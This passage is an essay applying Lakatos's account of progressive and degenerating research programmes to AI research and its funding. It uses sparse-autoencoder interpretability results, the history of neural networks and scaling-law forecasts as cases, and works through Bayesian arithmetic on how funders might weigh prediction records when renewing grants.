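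Revisions made after a failed prediction need to be judged together as well as one at a time. Lakatos imagines a physicist whose newly discovered planet strays from its calculated path. The physicist blames a second planet, too small for existing telescopes to detect, and an astronomer applies for a grant to build a bigger telescope. When the new telescope finds nothing, the physicist suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the planet, and a satellite goes up to look for the cloud. The satellite finds no cloud, so he blames a magnetic field for disturbing its instruments. Each proposal is testable and would have been a triumph if it had succeeded, so the problem is visible only to someone who looks at all three and sees that none has succeeded.

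### How much past success can excuse

Paul Meehl, the psychologist who proposed the index for numerical predictions, called this way of protecting a theory the Lakatosian defence. According to *Appraising and Amending Theories*, he held that a theory is worth defending only if it has already made precise and unexpected predictions, and that the revision must leave the theory's core unchanged and be derived from that core. According to *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, he combined Popper's emphasis on refutation with Lakatos's idea of progress, and judged a theory by its track record.

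Arithmetic supports Meehl. Suppose a prediction can come true only if the hard core and one auxiliary assumption are both right, and the auxiliary has a 70 per cent chance of being right. If past successes have raised the probability of the hard core to 95 per cent, the chance of a failure is 1 − 0.95 × 0.7, or 0.335, and after a failure the hard core still has a probability of 0.95 × 0.3 / 0.335, or about 85 per cent. If it had started at 50 per cent, the same failure would have lowered it to about 23 per cent (0.5 × 0.3 / 0.65). Most alignment agendas are at best in this second position, so their researchers have much less right to assume that an auxiliary is wrong than Newtonians had in 1846, who were in the first.

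Meehl (1990) worried about fields where nobody can tell which position a theory is in. He describes psychologists who finish a review of the research on a theory and still don't know whether to amend the theory or "give it up as a bad job". A young programme may have no record to consult. Its members can still defend it, but they should do so by testing the auxiliary they blame for the failure.

### A revision log

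Lakatos wanted failures to stay on record even when nobody acts on them. A programme can do this with a log that its members update after every miss:

1. Record the miss, with the original wording and probability.
2. Name the auxiliary assumption to blame, and give any evidence against it besides the miss.
3. Register a new prediction that follows from the revised version but not from the old one, with the probability under each.
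4. Set a date for settling it.
5. Keep a running count of how many revisions have paid off, how many have failed and how many are still open.

The table shows how three revisions would look in such a log. The last is by the researcher who tested small transformers on mazes and website visits.

| Miss | Assumption blamed | New prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranus leaves its calculated path | Astronomers know all the large planets | A planet near a stated point in the sky | Paid off |
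| Mercury's orbit turns too fast | There is no large mass inside Mercury's orbit | A planet that crosses the face of the sun | Failed |
| A network keeps the starting square of a maze | Networks don't copy early inputs forward unless they need them | Another network keeps the size of the first request in a website visit | Paid off |

A revision shouldn't count as a success if the old version made nearly the same prediction. A programme should also limit itself to perhaps two untested revisions at a time, because otherwise its members can answer each failure with another one. Some of the responses to the Cogitate results on consciousness could have been logged as revisions. For example, the suggestion that the missing synchrony occurs at other frequencies would become a proper revision once its supporters named the frequencies and a date for the test.

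### Sparse autoencoders

A recent case in AI interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, shows how hard it can be to decide what to blame for a failed prediction. A language model represents its input at each step as a long list of numbers, and a single number often responds to many unrelated things. Many researchers assume that the model still represents separate concepts, each as a pattern across the list.

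A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network meant to find these patterns. Researchers train it to rebuild each list by adding together a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. They then try to name each feature by looking at the text that activates it. The hard core of this research programme is the claim that models use separate, readable concepts, and an auxiliary assumption is that SAEs can find them.

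On 5 May 2024 the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would accomplish. When the paper came out that month, he graded them in *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May* (2024). Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* reproduces the list, and the table gives a shortened version.

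| Accomplishment | Casper's probability | In the paper? |
|---|---|---|
| People find the features readable | 99% | Yes |
| Turning hand-picked features up or down has the expected effect | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked demonstration of some useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Removing a harmful behaviour found in the SAE's training data, as well as other methods can | 25% | No |
| Retraining a model through its features, with better results than standard methods | 20% | No |
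| Using an SAE to strip out abilities that its training data did not show | 20% | No |
| Detecting abnormal inputs | 15% | No |
| Training a model to withstand interference with its features | 10% | No |
| Removing a fault that the SAE's training data did not show | 5% | No |
| Making edits that nobody had picked to suit the features | 5% | No |

Casper gave the paper 1 − p points for each accomplishment it contained and −p points for each one it lacked, where p was the probability he had assigned to that accomplishment. The paper scored −0.74, and he concluded that it had fallen short of his expectations. The score is the number of accomplishments in the paper, 3, minus the number he expected, 3.74. If the ten accomplishments were independent, luck would typically move the total by about one. His probabilities also implied a one-in-three chance that none of the seven harder accomplishments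 would appear, so −0.74 is little reason for disappointment.

Casper's main complaint doesn't depend on the score. He expected the first three results because earlier work had already achieved similar ones, and most of the other seven required SAEs to compete with other methods. So the paper's successes on his list were not novel in Lakatos's sense. But a "No" often meant only that Anthropic hadn't reported trying, and the predictions were Casper's, so nobody at Anthropic had committed to them.

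Readers defended the paper. One pointed out that outsiders could run some of the missing experiments, but only a company like Anthropic could test whether the method works on a very large model. He said he would be more inclined to agree with Casper if, within a year, Anthropic made no significant progress on evaluating the robustness of its approach. Another thought steering the model with features was already a practical use. Casper replied that Anthropic should have started from a fixed list of edits and compared SAEs with other ways of making them.

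The Manifold market was on whether anyone would achieve at least eight of the ten within a year on a comparable model. It resolved NO in June 2025. This is weak evidence, because the market's creator presumed that nobody had succeeded and invited objections, and because four of the harder seven could have been achieved without changing the result.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported a more direct test. They reasoned that SAEs should already make something new possible if they were ever going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception. They chose to test SAEs on recognising harmful requests, including requests disguised by tricks that had not appeared in training. They expected a detector built from a few SAE features to be less affected by accidental patterns in the training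 examples.

The rival method was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's activity by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the new tricks. A detector using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples, and one using about 20 features fit them but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new tricks.

As a revision log would require, the team then tested a possible cause of the failure. It suspected that its SAEs had seen too little chat, but training them further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. Smith and colleagues admitted that they still couldn't tell whether the model had no single concept of harmful intent or the SAE had missed it.

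*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides some evidence for blaming the SAEs. In one of its two tests, which used artificial data with known features, three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although they accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. This result doesn't test the hard core, because artificial data with built-in features can't show whether real models have such features.

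The team based its change of course on more than one experiment, since other groups had found similar problems. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) matched the apparent advantages of SAEs with simpler methods in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared when they tried hard to find a good alternative. DeepMind's team made basic SAE research a lower priority, kept SAEs as a tool, and said it might return if there was significant progress on their main flaws. That is a sensible way to stop, but the condition for returning would be clearer with a number, such as an SAE detector coming within two percentage points of the linear probe on new tricks.

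### New predictions or lower goals

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce a better detector, because the experiment really tested whether detectors work better when they use only a few concepts. He saw the result as evidence against interpretability in general more than against SAEs. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that several attempts on other tasks had also failed, and that it shouldn't be so hard to find good uses for such a promising method.

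Marks was right that the link between SAEs and better detectors was weak, but the team had chosen a task where it thought SAEs might have an advantage. If researchers discounted every such task after seeing the results, no test could count against the method.

Marks also named a use he considered more promising, removing an unwanted influence from a model without examples that isolate it. His own group had done this with gender in a system that guessed people's professions from short biographies. Somebody later found that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks accepted that this made him less confident that the method would work on harder cases, but not that it undermined the general argument. He could turn this defence into a testable revision by naming a harder case, a rival method and a date.

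Lowering a goal after a failed prediction can be an improvement if the new goal comes with a stricter test. DeepMind's researchers had first hoped that SAEs would break a model's activity down completely into clear concepts. That goal was almost impossible to fail, because nobody had a list of a model's true concepts to compare with an SAE's features. The researchers then lowered their goal, and some of the team came to regard SAEs as closer to a way of sorting data into clusters. Lakatos would have called this a retreat, since it predicted nothing new, but the team could at least measure whether SAEs beat a probe.

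Not everyone accepts the negative results. *Methodological disaster zone* mentions a paper that claims SAEs can outperform simple methods at steering models, in reply to one that found the opposite. The programme's aims had also been changing before DeepMind's tests. Chris Olah, one of the field's founders, wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that his view of the field's most important open problems had changed within a year.

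The clearest case of a change that brought new predictions came in May 2026. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues moved from dividing up a model's activity to dividing up its parameters, the fixed numbers that training produces. They looked for a set of simple parts of which only a few matter for any given input. Switching off any combination of the others should then leave the model's output unchanged. While training these parts, they searched for the combinations that would change the output most.

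Researchers can check one consequence of this requirement, which is that the new method should avoid splitting one concept into many narrow ones, as SAEs often do. Bushnaq and colleagues found less splitting than in methods based on activity, and they changed how a model predicts emoticons by editing its parts by hand. These are new results that follow from the reason for the change, but they come from a model with only 67 million parameters, and the team chose its own edit. A good entry for the log would be Casper's last item, a comparison with the best existing editing method on ten edits chosen by an outsider.

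### Reviews instead of automatic stops

It is a mistake for a funder to end a young programme after a fixed number of failed predictions, because its early predictions depend on crude auxiliary assumptions. Some programmes, including neural networks, have needed decades to succeed. Lakatos wanted a young programme "sheltered for a while" from an established rival, provided that it would count as progressive if the rival didn't exist. He suspected that economists had resisted Popper's method partly because strict refutation destroys young programmes.

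Suppose a funder supports 100 young programmes, of which 20 are good. Predictions from a programme's hard core come true 40 per cent of the time in good programmes and 10 per cent of the time in bad ones. If the funder stops every programme whose first three predictions all fail, it will stop about 4 good ones (20 × 0.6³) and 58 bad ones (80 × 0.9³). If three failures instead lead to an outside review, and the reviewers are right four times out of five, the funder will stop about 1 good programme and 47 bad ones. Adding the review saves three or four good programmes but lets about 12 bad ones continue, which is worthwhile if successful programmes are rare and valuable.

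An automatic stop also gives a team a strong reason to register only safe predictions. If a miss leads to a review instead, the team can still lose its grant, but it can try to show that the fault lay elsewhere.

It would be reasonable to hold a review after two failed revisions in a row, or when an abandonment condition the team had set is met. The reviewers should include someone who rejects the hard core and someone who knows the experiments well. They should read the log and find out whether anyone tested the blamed assumption separately. They should also look for a rival that explains the programme's successes and predicts more, because Lakatos thought only such a rival gives an objective reason to eliminate a programme. They could then recommend full funding, a small grant to test one doubtful assumption, or no new money.

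Reviewers may be too lenient, especially in a small field where they know the team. If every review ends in another extension, the funder again faces Feyerabend's objection that a standard without a time limit forbids nothing. One answer is to reverse the default at the second review. The grant continues after the first review unless the reviewers find a reason to stop it, but ends after the second unless they can point to a revision that has succeeded since the first, or explain in public why the programme needs more time.

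## What an advance record would have said about neural networks

A funder who ended grants under such rules would probably have stopped funding neural networks at least once, although today's AI systems are built from them. The programme's hard core is the claim that a machine can learn to recognise things by adjusting the connections between many simple units, without anyone writing rules for it. Documents from the time show roughly how the programme would have looked to a funder scoring its predictions in 1970, 1995 and 2012.

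### Rosenblatt's predictions and the view from 1970

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, introduced a machine called the perceptron in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, light sensors feed a set of units through fixed, random connections. Each unit supports one of two answers, such as "square" or "circle", and gains strength faster when the machine gives that answer. During training, the experimenter forces the machine to give the right answers. After training, the machine classifies a new picture by comparing the total signal for each answer.

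Some of Rosenblatt's predictions were very precise, while others were bolder and much vaguer. Rosenblatt (1958) calculated that a perceptron with 100 units for each answer, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would recognise a shape it had seen before with probability 0.92 and a new one with probability 0.85. With unlimited training, both probabilities would converge to 0.887.

| Prediction in 1958 | Deadline | Position in 1970 |
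|---|---|---|
| A perceptron will tell squares from circles at the calculated rates | None | Rosenblatt had reported that simulations confirmed the theory's main predictions |
| A working machine will sort what it sees into meaningful classes without training | "Within the next year" | Unclear. His group had a machine by early 1961, but its existence does not settle the claim |
| Perceptrons can read print and handwriting and respond to spoken commands | None ("in principle") | Open |
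| Perceptrons may help to translate speech, write abstracts and land aircraft | None | Open |

The simulations were a good check on Rosenblatt's mathematics, but they could not show that the method would work on faces or speech. He warned readers not to expect practical applications soon and said the next stage might take ten years.

The press was less careful. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* quotes a *New York Times* headline from July 1958, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". Rosenblatt compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" in *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962), but he had encouraged them. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes his claim that people could build brains that would reproduce themselves on an assembly line and be conscious of their existence.

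The programme's main funder was no more sceptical. The Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1958) described the perceptron largely in the same words as Rosenblatt's own article, and reported that every simulation had shown an ability to teach itself. That summer, Rosenblatt wrote only that simulations of the self-teaching version were under way. An earlier version, left untrained, had ended up giving the same answer to everything. He had then changed the theory so that a unit's strength faded over time, and proved that the new version would form meaningful classes. This was a proper revision because it made a new prediction, but the funder announced success before the tests were complete.

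Rosenblatt also changed his account of what the programme was for. By 1961 he was calling the perceptron "first and foremost a brain model" and complaining that critics had mistaken it for an engineering project. He had been interested in the brain from the start, but had also suggested that the work might lead to automatic translators and pilots. Neural networks later succeeded as engineering, so if a funder had recorded the programme's hard core as a claim about brains, that success would have counted much less in its favour.

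Minsky and Papert, the programme's best-known critics, estimated in *Perceptrons* (1969) that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with such machines, with "generally disappointing" results. The machines did well on very simple problems but quickly got worse on harder ones, and making them larger or running them longer usually helped little.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert also proved that certain perceptrons could not do some tasks. One theorem is about machines whose units each take input from only a small patch of a picture. Such a machine adds up the units' weighted signals and compares the total with a threshold, and it can't always tell whether a figure is all in one piece. Suppose a long figure is in two pieces, and redrawing either end would join them, but redrawing both would separate them again. The machine has to give the original figure a total below its threshold, say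 −1 against a threshold of 0. To recognise the joined figures, it must gain more than 1 from each change, say 2. No unit covers both ends, so the two gains add up when both ends are redrawn. The total is then +3, and the machine wrongly reports a single piece.

The theorem does not cover machines that can adjust several layers of connections, for which Minsky and Papert gave only their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". In *Our Intuitive Judgment That the Extension Is Sterile*, O'Toole (2026) dates the remark to 1969 and calls it the greatest misjudgement in the history of modern technology. That seems harsh, because Minsky and Papert also called testing the judgement an important research problem and allowed that someone might find a powerful theorem about how such machines learn. As a forecast, though, the remark lacked a date, a probability and a definition of "sterile".

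A proper bet was possible, because Rosenblatt's group was already working on machines with more layers. His 1962 book has several chapters on them, and he later announced simulations of four-layer perceptrons. The two sides could have bet on whether such a machine would beat the best single-layer one at reading handwritten letters by 1980. But the critics might well have won, since a good way to train several layers became widely known only in 1986.

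A funder in 1970 would therefore have seen one precise success in simulation, one unclear result, several undated promises and a strong theoretical objection, and could reasonably have called the programme degenerating. Papert (1988) later wrote that readers had taken *Perceptrons* as proof that neural networks were dead, although it had shown "something much less than this". A careful scorekeeper would have noticed the difference, but would still have had no confirmed prediction about multi-layer machines to weigh against the criticism.

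### The wagers of 1995

Backpropagation revived the programme and was its most important training method. It starts from the error in a network's answer and works backwards through the layers to find how each connection should change. Hinton (2012), in his lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*, credits Paul Werbos with probably the first proper version, in a thesis of 1974. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues, all supporters of the programme, reinvented it in 1981 but gave it up after it didn't work very well on the one problem they tried. Hinton tried again in 1985 and got good results. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, the paper that followed set off a new wave of enthusiasm.

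By 1995 the enthusiasm had attracted critics. The statistician Leo Breiman complained that such networks had become the "current panacea" of machine learning. Breiman (1995) described images of healthy and diseased bones that a neural network had classified with 95 per cent accuracy, while crude runs of decision trees, a simpler method, reached 96 per cent. A newer rival, the support vector machine, learns only one layer of connections but learns it very efficiently. Hinton concedes that it needed less expertise, gave more repeatable results and had a better theory behind it.

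In that year Larry Jackel, who led a research group at Bell Labs, made two bets with Vladimir Vapnik, the leading advocate of support vector machines:

- Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand in theory why large networks trained by backpropagation worked well on large data sets, and could state the conditions and bounds. Vapnik bet that they wouldn't, and added that he would still win if he was the one who worked it out.
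- Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody would be using large networks of that kind. Jackel took the other side.

Jackel lost the first bet because no such theory had appeared by 2000. Vapnik lost the second because people were still using the networks in 2005.

These bets were much better than the predictions of 1958 and 1969, because they had dates and a named opponent. But a funder would have learned almost nothing from them. Vapnik would lose the second bet if even a few people still used neural networks in 2005, and companies were already using them to detect credit card fraud. Suppose the chance of some use in 2005 was 0.99 if the programme's hard core was right and 0.9 if it was wrong. Jackel's win would have a likelihood ratio of 1.1. His loss on the first bet is hardly evidence against the hard core, since networks can work without anyone knowing why.

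Asking how many leading researchers used neural networks would have been more informative, but the answer would have favoured Vapnik. According to Hinton, most serious machine-learning researchers had given up on backpropagation by the late 1990s. A funder who checked the score in 1995 would have seen some useful applications, and a few years later would have seen the programme losing to a rival.

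In 2012, when his side was winning, Hinton attributed the earlier failures of neural networks to computers that were thousands of times too slow, labelled datasets that were hundreds of times too small, and badly chosen initial connection strengths. In 1995 this explanation would have sounded like an excuse, much like the claim that a bigger telescope would find the missing planet.

Supporters of neural networks could have predicted that once computers were a thousand times faster and labelled data sets a hundred times larger, multi-layer networks would beat support vector machines at recognising objects in photographs. This would have been a good conditional prediction, and a novel one, because many critics would have disagreed. But if computers doubled in speed every 18 months, a thousandfold increase would take about 15 years, so a funder would have had to wait until about 2010 for the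 answer.

### 2012 and the forecasts that followed

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network in ImageNet, a yearly contest to recognise objects in photographs. The right label was missing from the network's five best guesses 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The network had about 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million labelled images. Rosenblatt had thought an "amazingly small number of units" would be enough for sophisticated tasks.

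The result was a large victory over strong rivals on a public test, so a funder in 2012 would have had to change their mind quickly about the programme's hard core. They would have had less reason to credit its supporters with foresight, because no well-known forecast had given a date or a margin for such a win.

The programme's numerical forecasts of large systems came later. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues studied how a language model's loss depends on its size. The loss is the model's average logarithmic score when it predicts each next piece of text, so lower is better. With enough data and training, they found that

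L = (K / N)^0.076

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and K is a constant. Making a model ten times larger therefore multiplies its loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84. Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that their trends for data and computing power would contradict each other at very large scales. They expected the laws to break down before then, perhaps at around a trillion parameters, though they called this estimate highly uncertain.

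*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gave advice on how to spend extra computing power that soon turned out to be wrong. Given ten times as much, it recommended making a model about 5.5 times larger and training it on only 1.8 times as much text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Hoffmann's team then used the same computing power as DeepMind's largest model to train one a quarter of its size on over four times as much text, and the smaller model did better on most tests. The new advice changed the research programme's protective belt and led to a better model.

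OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's final loss on computer code that was not in its training data. The company fitted a curve to the losses of smaller models, which had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and extended it to GPT-4. The result was very close to the forecast. OpenAI reported that it had made the forecast shortly after training began, without looking at partial results, but it published the forecast together with the outcome. Outsiders have to take its word for the date, which a hash of the forecast published at the time would have proved.

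The forecast was impressive as engineering, but it only extended a trend, so it gives limited support to any deeper theory of why networks learn. It is mainly evidence against the view that larger networks would soon stop improving, as Minsky and Papert had observed of the perceptrons of their time.

### Loss and abilities

A forecast of a model's loss doesn't show what the model will be able to do. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right independently with probability p. It gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵, which is about 3 per cent when p is 0.5, 33 per cent when p is 0.8 and 77 per cent when p is 0.95. Steady progress on single digits can therefore look like a sudden new ability. Researchers who know p and how it is changing can predict the jump, but they often don't know which smaller skills a task depends on.

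OpenAI did forecast one ability, GPT-4's success rate on a set of short programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were fairly accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI also reported a trend that reversed. Larger models had been getting worse at judging whether a bet was wise regardless of its outcome, but GPT-4 was very good at it.

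The programme has a good record of predicting loss but a much weaker one of predicting abilities. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported that it had predicted its largest model's score on a science test from much smaller models, and that the prediction was only slightly too low. But in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie and colleagues re-examined published results on many tasks and found that performance followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39 per cent of cases. Much recent progress in AI has also come from further training after the stage the original laws describe.

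### A case chosen because it succeeded

The programme's record begins with exaggerated claims, continues with decades of few confirmed predictions, and ends with a burst of success once data and computing power had grown. People study this case because it succeeded. Other programmes began in a similar way and never recovered, so this one does not show that a funder should be patient with every programme that has a poor early record.

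Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to give computers common sense by having people write down everyday facts and rules. In 1986 he estimated that this would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. Over the following decades, people entered millions of rules. Cyc found some commercial uses but never produced a machine with general common sense. Its supporters could always say that it needed more rules, just as Hinton's side could say that networks needed more data. In 1995 a funder could not have told from the two programmes' past predictions which excuse was right.

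If nine out of ten programmes with such a record fail, a historian who studies only the famous recoveries will still find that patience worked every time. A fairer test would take a random sample of programmes from a funder's list of grants in, say, 1970. Readers who didn't know how the programmes had turned out would score the documents from that time, and someone else would compare the scores with what happened later. Neural networks would be hard to include, because almost everyone now knows how they turned out.

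The surviving quotations are also a biased sample. People remember Minsky and Papert's judgment of "sterile" because it was wrong, while hardly anyone collects the pessimistic forecasts from 1969 that came true.

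## How far funders can rely on such records

Lakatos gave funders conflicting guidance about how to use a programme's record. In "History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions", first published in 1971, he compared the difference between appraisal and advice to the difference between calling something good and saying that someone ought to do it. Later in the essay, though, he wrote that scientists who stick to a degenerating programme can do so "mostly only in private", because journals should refuse their papers. He added that research foundations should also "refuse money".

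Lakatos didn't think anyone could make these decisions by formula. In a footnote he compared them to a trial in which a judge tells the jury to decide whether each programme is progressing or degenerating. The jurors have to use common sense and may disagree, for instance about whether a fact is really new, so he also wanted a right of appeal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes him as declining to advise grant-giving agencies as well as scientists, but that is hard to reconcile with his statement that foundations should deny funding.

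In Motterlini's dialogue, Feyerabend compares Lakatos to Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde, because Lakatos first lets scientists work on whatever they like and then asks editors and foundations to make the work very difficult. If editors and foundations ignore his standards, no one enforces them. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to a police force that can call people criminals but never arrest them.

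Feyerabend's objection about time limits also applies to refusing grants. In his contribution to *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, edited by Lakatos and Musgrave, he asks, "If you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" In a passage of *Against Method* that the blog post *Feyerabend 16* (2018) reproduces, he concludes that nobody can rationally criticise a scientist who stays with a degenerating programme.

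That may be true of a scientist, who mainly risks their own time. It is less convincing for a funder, because money that keeps one agenda going is not available to another. In Motterlini's dialogue, Lakatos similarly says that programmes chosen at random are not all equally promising, so it may be sensible to give most, but not all, resources to the one that has been progressing. He also claims that in the history of physics, nobody who stuck with a badly degenerating programme when a progressive rival was available ever made it progressive again. Neural networks are at least a partial counterexample from outside physics.

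### When a record changes a grant

Suppose an alignment agenda has a 5 per cent chance of mattering greatly, or odds of 1 to 19. If the probability of a good prediction record is 0.8 when the agenda matters and 0.2 when it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 4. A good record then raises the odds to 4 to 19, or about 17 per cent. A poor record has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25, and lowers the probability to about 1.3 per cent.

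Whether a record of predictions affects a grant decision depends on how much is at stake. Suppose renewing a grant costs £1 million, which could do £1 million worth of good elsewhere. The funder should renew if the probability that the research agenda matters, multiplied by the grant's value if it does, is more than £1 million.

| Worth of the grant if the agenda matters | Expected worth with no record | After a good record | After a poor record | Effect of the record |
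|---|---|---|---|---|
| £4 million | £0.2 million | £0.7 million | £0.05 million | None: refuse anyway |
| £10 million | £0.5 million | £1.7 million | £0.13 million | A good record wins the grant |
| £30 million | £1.5 million | £5.2 million | £0.39 million | A poor record loses it |
| £100 million | £5 million | £17.4 million | £1.3 million | None: renew anyway |

A good record changes the decision only if the grant would be worth between about 6 and 20 times its cost, and a poor record only if it would be worth between 20 and 77 times its cost. If the grant would be worth less than 6 or more than 77 times its cost, the funder will make the same decision whether the record is good or poor, and has no reason to pay for one.

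A funder can use the same numbers to work out how much to spend on a record. Without a record, a funder who values success at £10 million would refuse the £1 million grant and gain nothing. With one, the funder would renew 23 per cent of the time (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2). In 4 per cent of all cases, the funder would renew an agenda that matters. The average gain is 0.04 × 10 − 0.23 × 1, or £0.17 million, so the forecasts, judges and staff time should together cost less than £170,000.

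Funders can also divide their money between agendas, and then even a modest difference between two records affects the grants. Research usually has diminishing returns, so suppose that an agenda needs four times the money to do twice as much good. Suppose also that two agendas would be equally valuable if they mattered. The best division is then in proportion to the squares of their probabilities of mattering. With probabilities of 17 and 5 per cent, the first agenda should get about 92 per cent of the money and the second 8 per cent. This supports the advice to give the progressing programme most, but not all, of the resources.

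### Why the ratio is usually lower

A ratio of 4 is probably far too high, because predictions test whether an agenda's hard core is right, not whether the agenda will matter. A correct theory of how small transformers represent uncertainty may never make AI systems safer. An agenda can also be useful even if its hard core is wrong. Activation engineering, for example, would still work if shard theory were false.

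Suppose the hard core is right in 70 per cent of the agendas that matter and 30 per cent of those that don't. A good record still has a probability of 0.8 if the hard core is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. The probability of a good record is then:

- 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 if the agenda matters
- 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 if it doesn't

The ratio falls from 4 to about 1.6. A good record then raises the probability that the agenda matters from 5 per cent to only about 8 per cent, and a poor one lowers it to about 3 per cent. The record now affects the decision only if the grant would be worth between about 13 and 32 times its cost. If the funder splits money between this agenda, with a good record, and one still at 5 per cent, the first agenda's share falls from 92 to 71 per cent.

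Some useful agendas will also have almost nothing to test in their first few years, as with multilayer neural networks in 1970. If agendas that matter and agendas that don't are equally likely to have an empty record, an empty record has a ratio of 1 and the probability should stay at 5 per cent. A funder who treated an empty record as a poor one would lower the probability to 1.3 per cent and turn down many young agendas for no good reason.

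A record partly reflects the team's talent and money. In an appendix to his chapter in the volume he edited with Musgrave, Lakatos wrote that a brilliant group of scholars, with rich backers to pay for a few well-planned tests, "might succeed in pushing any fantastic programme ahead". If he was right, a good record may give a funder more reason to back the team's next idea than to believe its present one. A funder who cuts a programme's budget after a bad start also makes it harder for the team to improve its record. Funders can reduce this problem by comparing programmes that have had similar amounts of money and staff.

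### The case from hits-based giving

The most serious objection to using these records comes from funders who expect most of their grants to fail. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, calls its approach hits-based giving. In a 2016 essay of that title, co-founder Holden Karnofsky compared it to venture capital, where a few enormous successes can make up for many failures. He was open to funding work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail if the possible benefit was large enough.

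Suppose such a funder supports 100 agendas, of which five will matter, and renews only those with a good record. With the original probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the funder will keep four of the five that matter and 19 of the other 95. This saves the cost of 77 renewals but loses one agenda that matters. If that agenda is worth more than the 77 renewals would have cost, the funder would have done better to ignore the records and renew every grant.

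The funder may lose more than that, because teams know the rule when they choose their projects. If one of the four surviving teams had swapped its bold idea for a safer one to get a good record, the funder would lose two hits instead of one. Using the records would then be a mistake if a hit is worth more than about 39 renewals.

This is a strong argument against renewing grants by score alone, but a weaker one against keeping records, because an unsuccessful project can still produce good forecasts. A team might say that its method has a 10 per cent chance of working on the largest models by 2028. If the method fails, the Brier penalty is only 0.01, and if outsiders also said 10 per cent, the team scores the same as they do. A proper scoring rule therefore doesn't penalise a team for pursuing a long shot if it forecasts the odds honestly, though funders do if they merely count failed projects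 or expect every application to promise success.

Hits-based funders especially need evidence other than hits. If each grant has a 5 per cent chance of success, a funder with good judgement will still have no successes in 20 grants about 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). It could take decades to learn from hits alone whether a funder's judgement is good. Predictions that come due within a year or two can reveal some mistakes much sooner, such as a habit of believing teams that say their method will work on larger models.

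Records can also help when two agendas both claim to be long shots with enormous benefits. A funder can't compare promises about the distant future, but can ask both teams the same questions about next year's AI models and compare their answers. These answers can be useful even before the results are known. If a team's application says that its method "will scale", but its members give this a probability of only 0.3 when asked, the funder learns that the team is less confident than its application suggests.

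### Renewals, questions and disclosure

Records are more useful for renewing grants than for awarding first ones. A new team has no record, and funding it is only a decision to explore an idea. NYU's lecture slides *Lakatos Laudan Feyerabend* explain that the American philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a research tradition and pursuing it. He thought a scientist could rationally accept the mainstream tradition while working on a marginal one that is progressing faster. He also observed that scientists tend to take up a new tradition long before its results justify accepting it over its rivals. A funder who required a good record from the start would rule out this early work.

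A small first grant can also pay for the record itself. Suppose success would be worth £15 million and has a 5 per cent chance, so a £1 million grant is not worthwhile. For £200,000, the team could spend a year testing its first predictions before the funder decides on the larger grant. If a good record still has a ratio of 4, the record is worth 0.04 × 15 − 0.23 × 1, or £0.37 million, which is more than it costs. If the ratio is 1.6, the record is worth only about £73,000, and the tests would have to produce something else of value to justify the money.

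At renewal, the funder should use the record to decide what to ask the team, not how much to pay it. A formula that turned scores into budgets would treat a ratio of 1.6 as if it were 4, since nobody knows the true figure. A reviewer can instead ask why the team was so sure of a prediction that failed, or why it registered nothing that follows from its hard core, and the team may have a good answer. The funder should also allow the right of appeal that Lakatos wanted, preferably to someone who didn't make the original decision. Questioning the team is slower than applying a formula and leaves more room for favouritism, so the reviewer should write down how the record affected the decision.

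It also seems better to reward teams for reporting on their predictions than for being accurate. A funder could hold back the last 5 per cent of a grant until the team has reported the outcome of every prediction that has come due. The payment would be the same whether the predictions came true or not, so the team would gain nothing from choosing safe ones.

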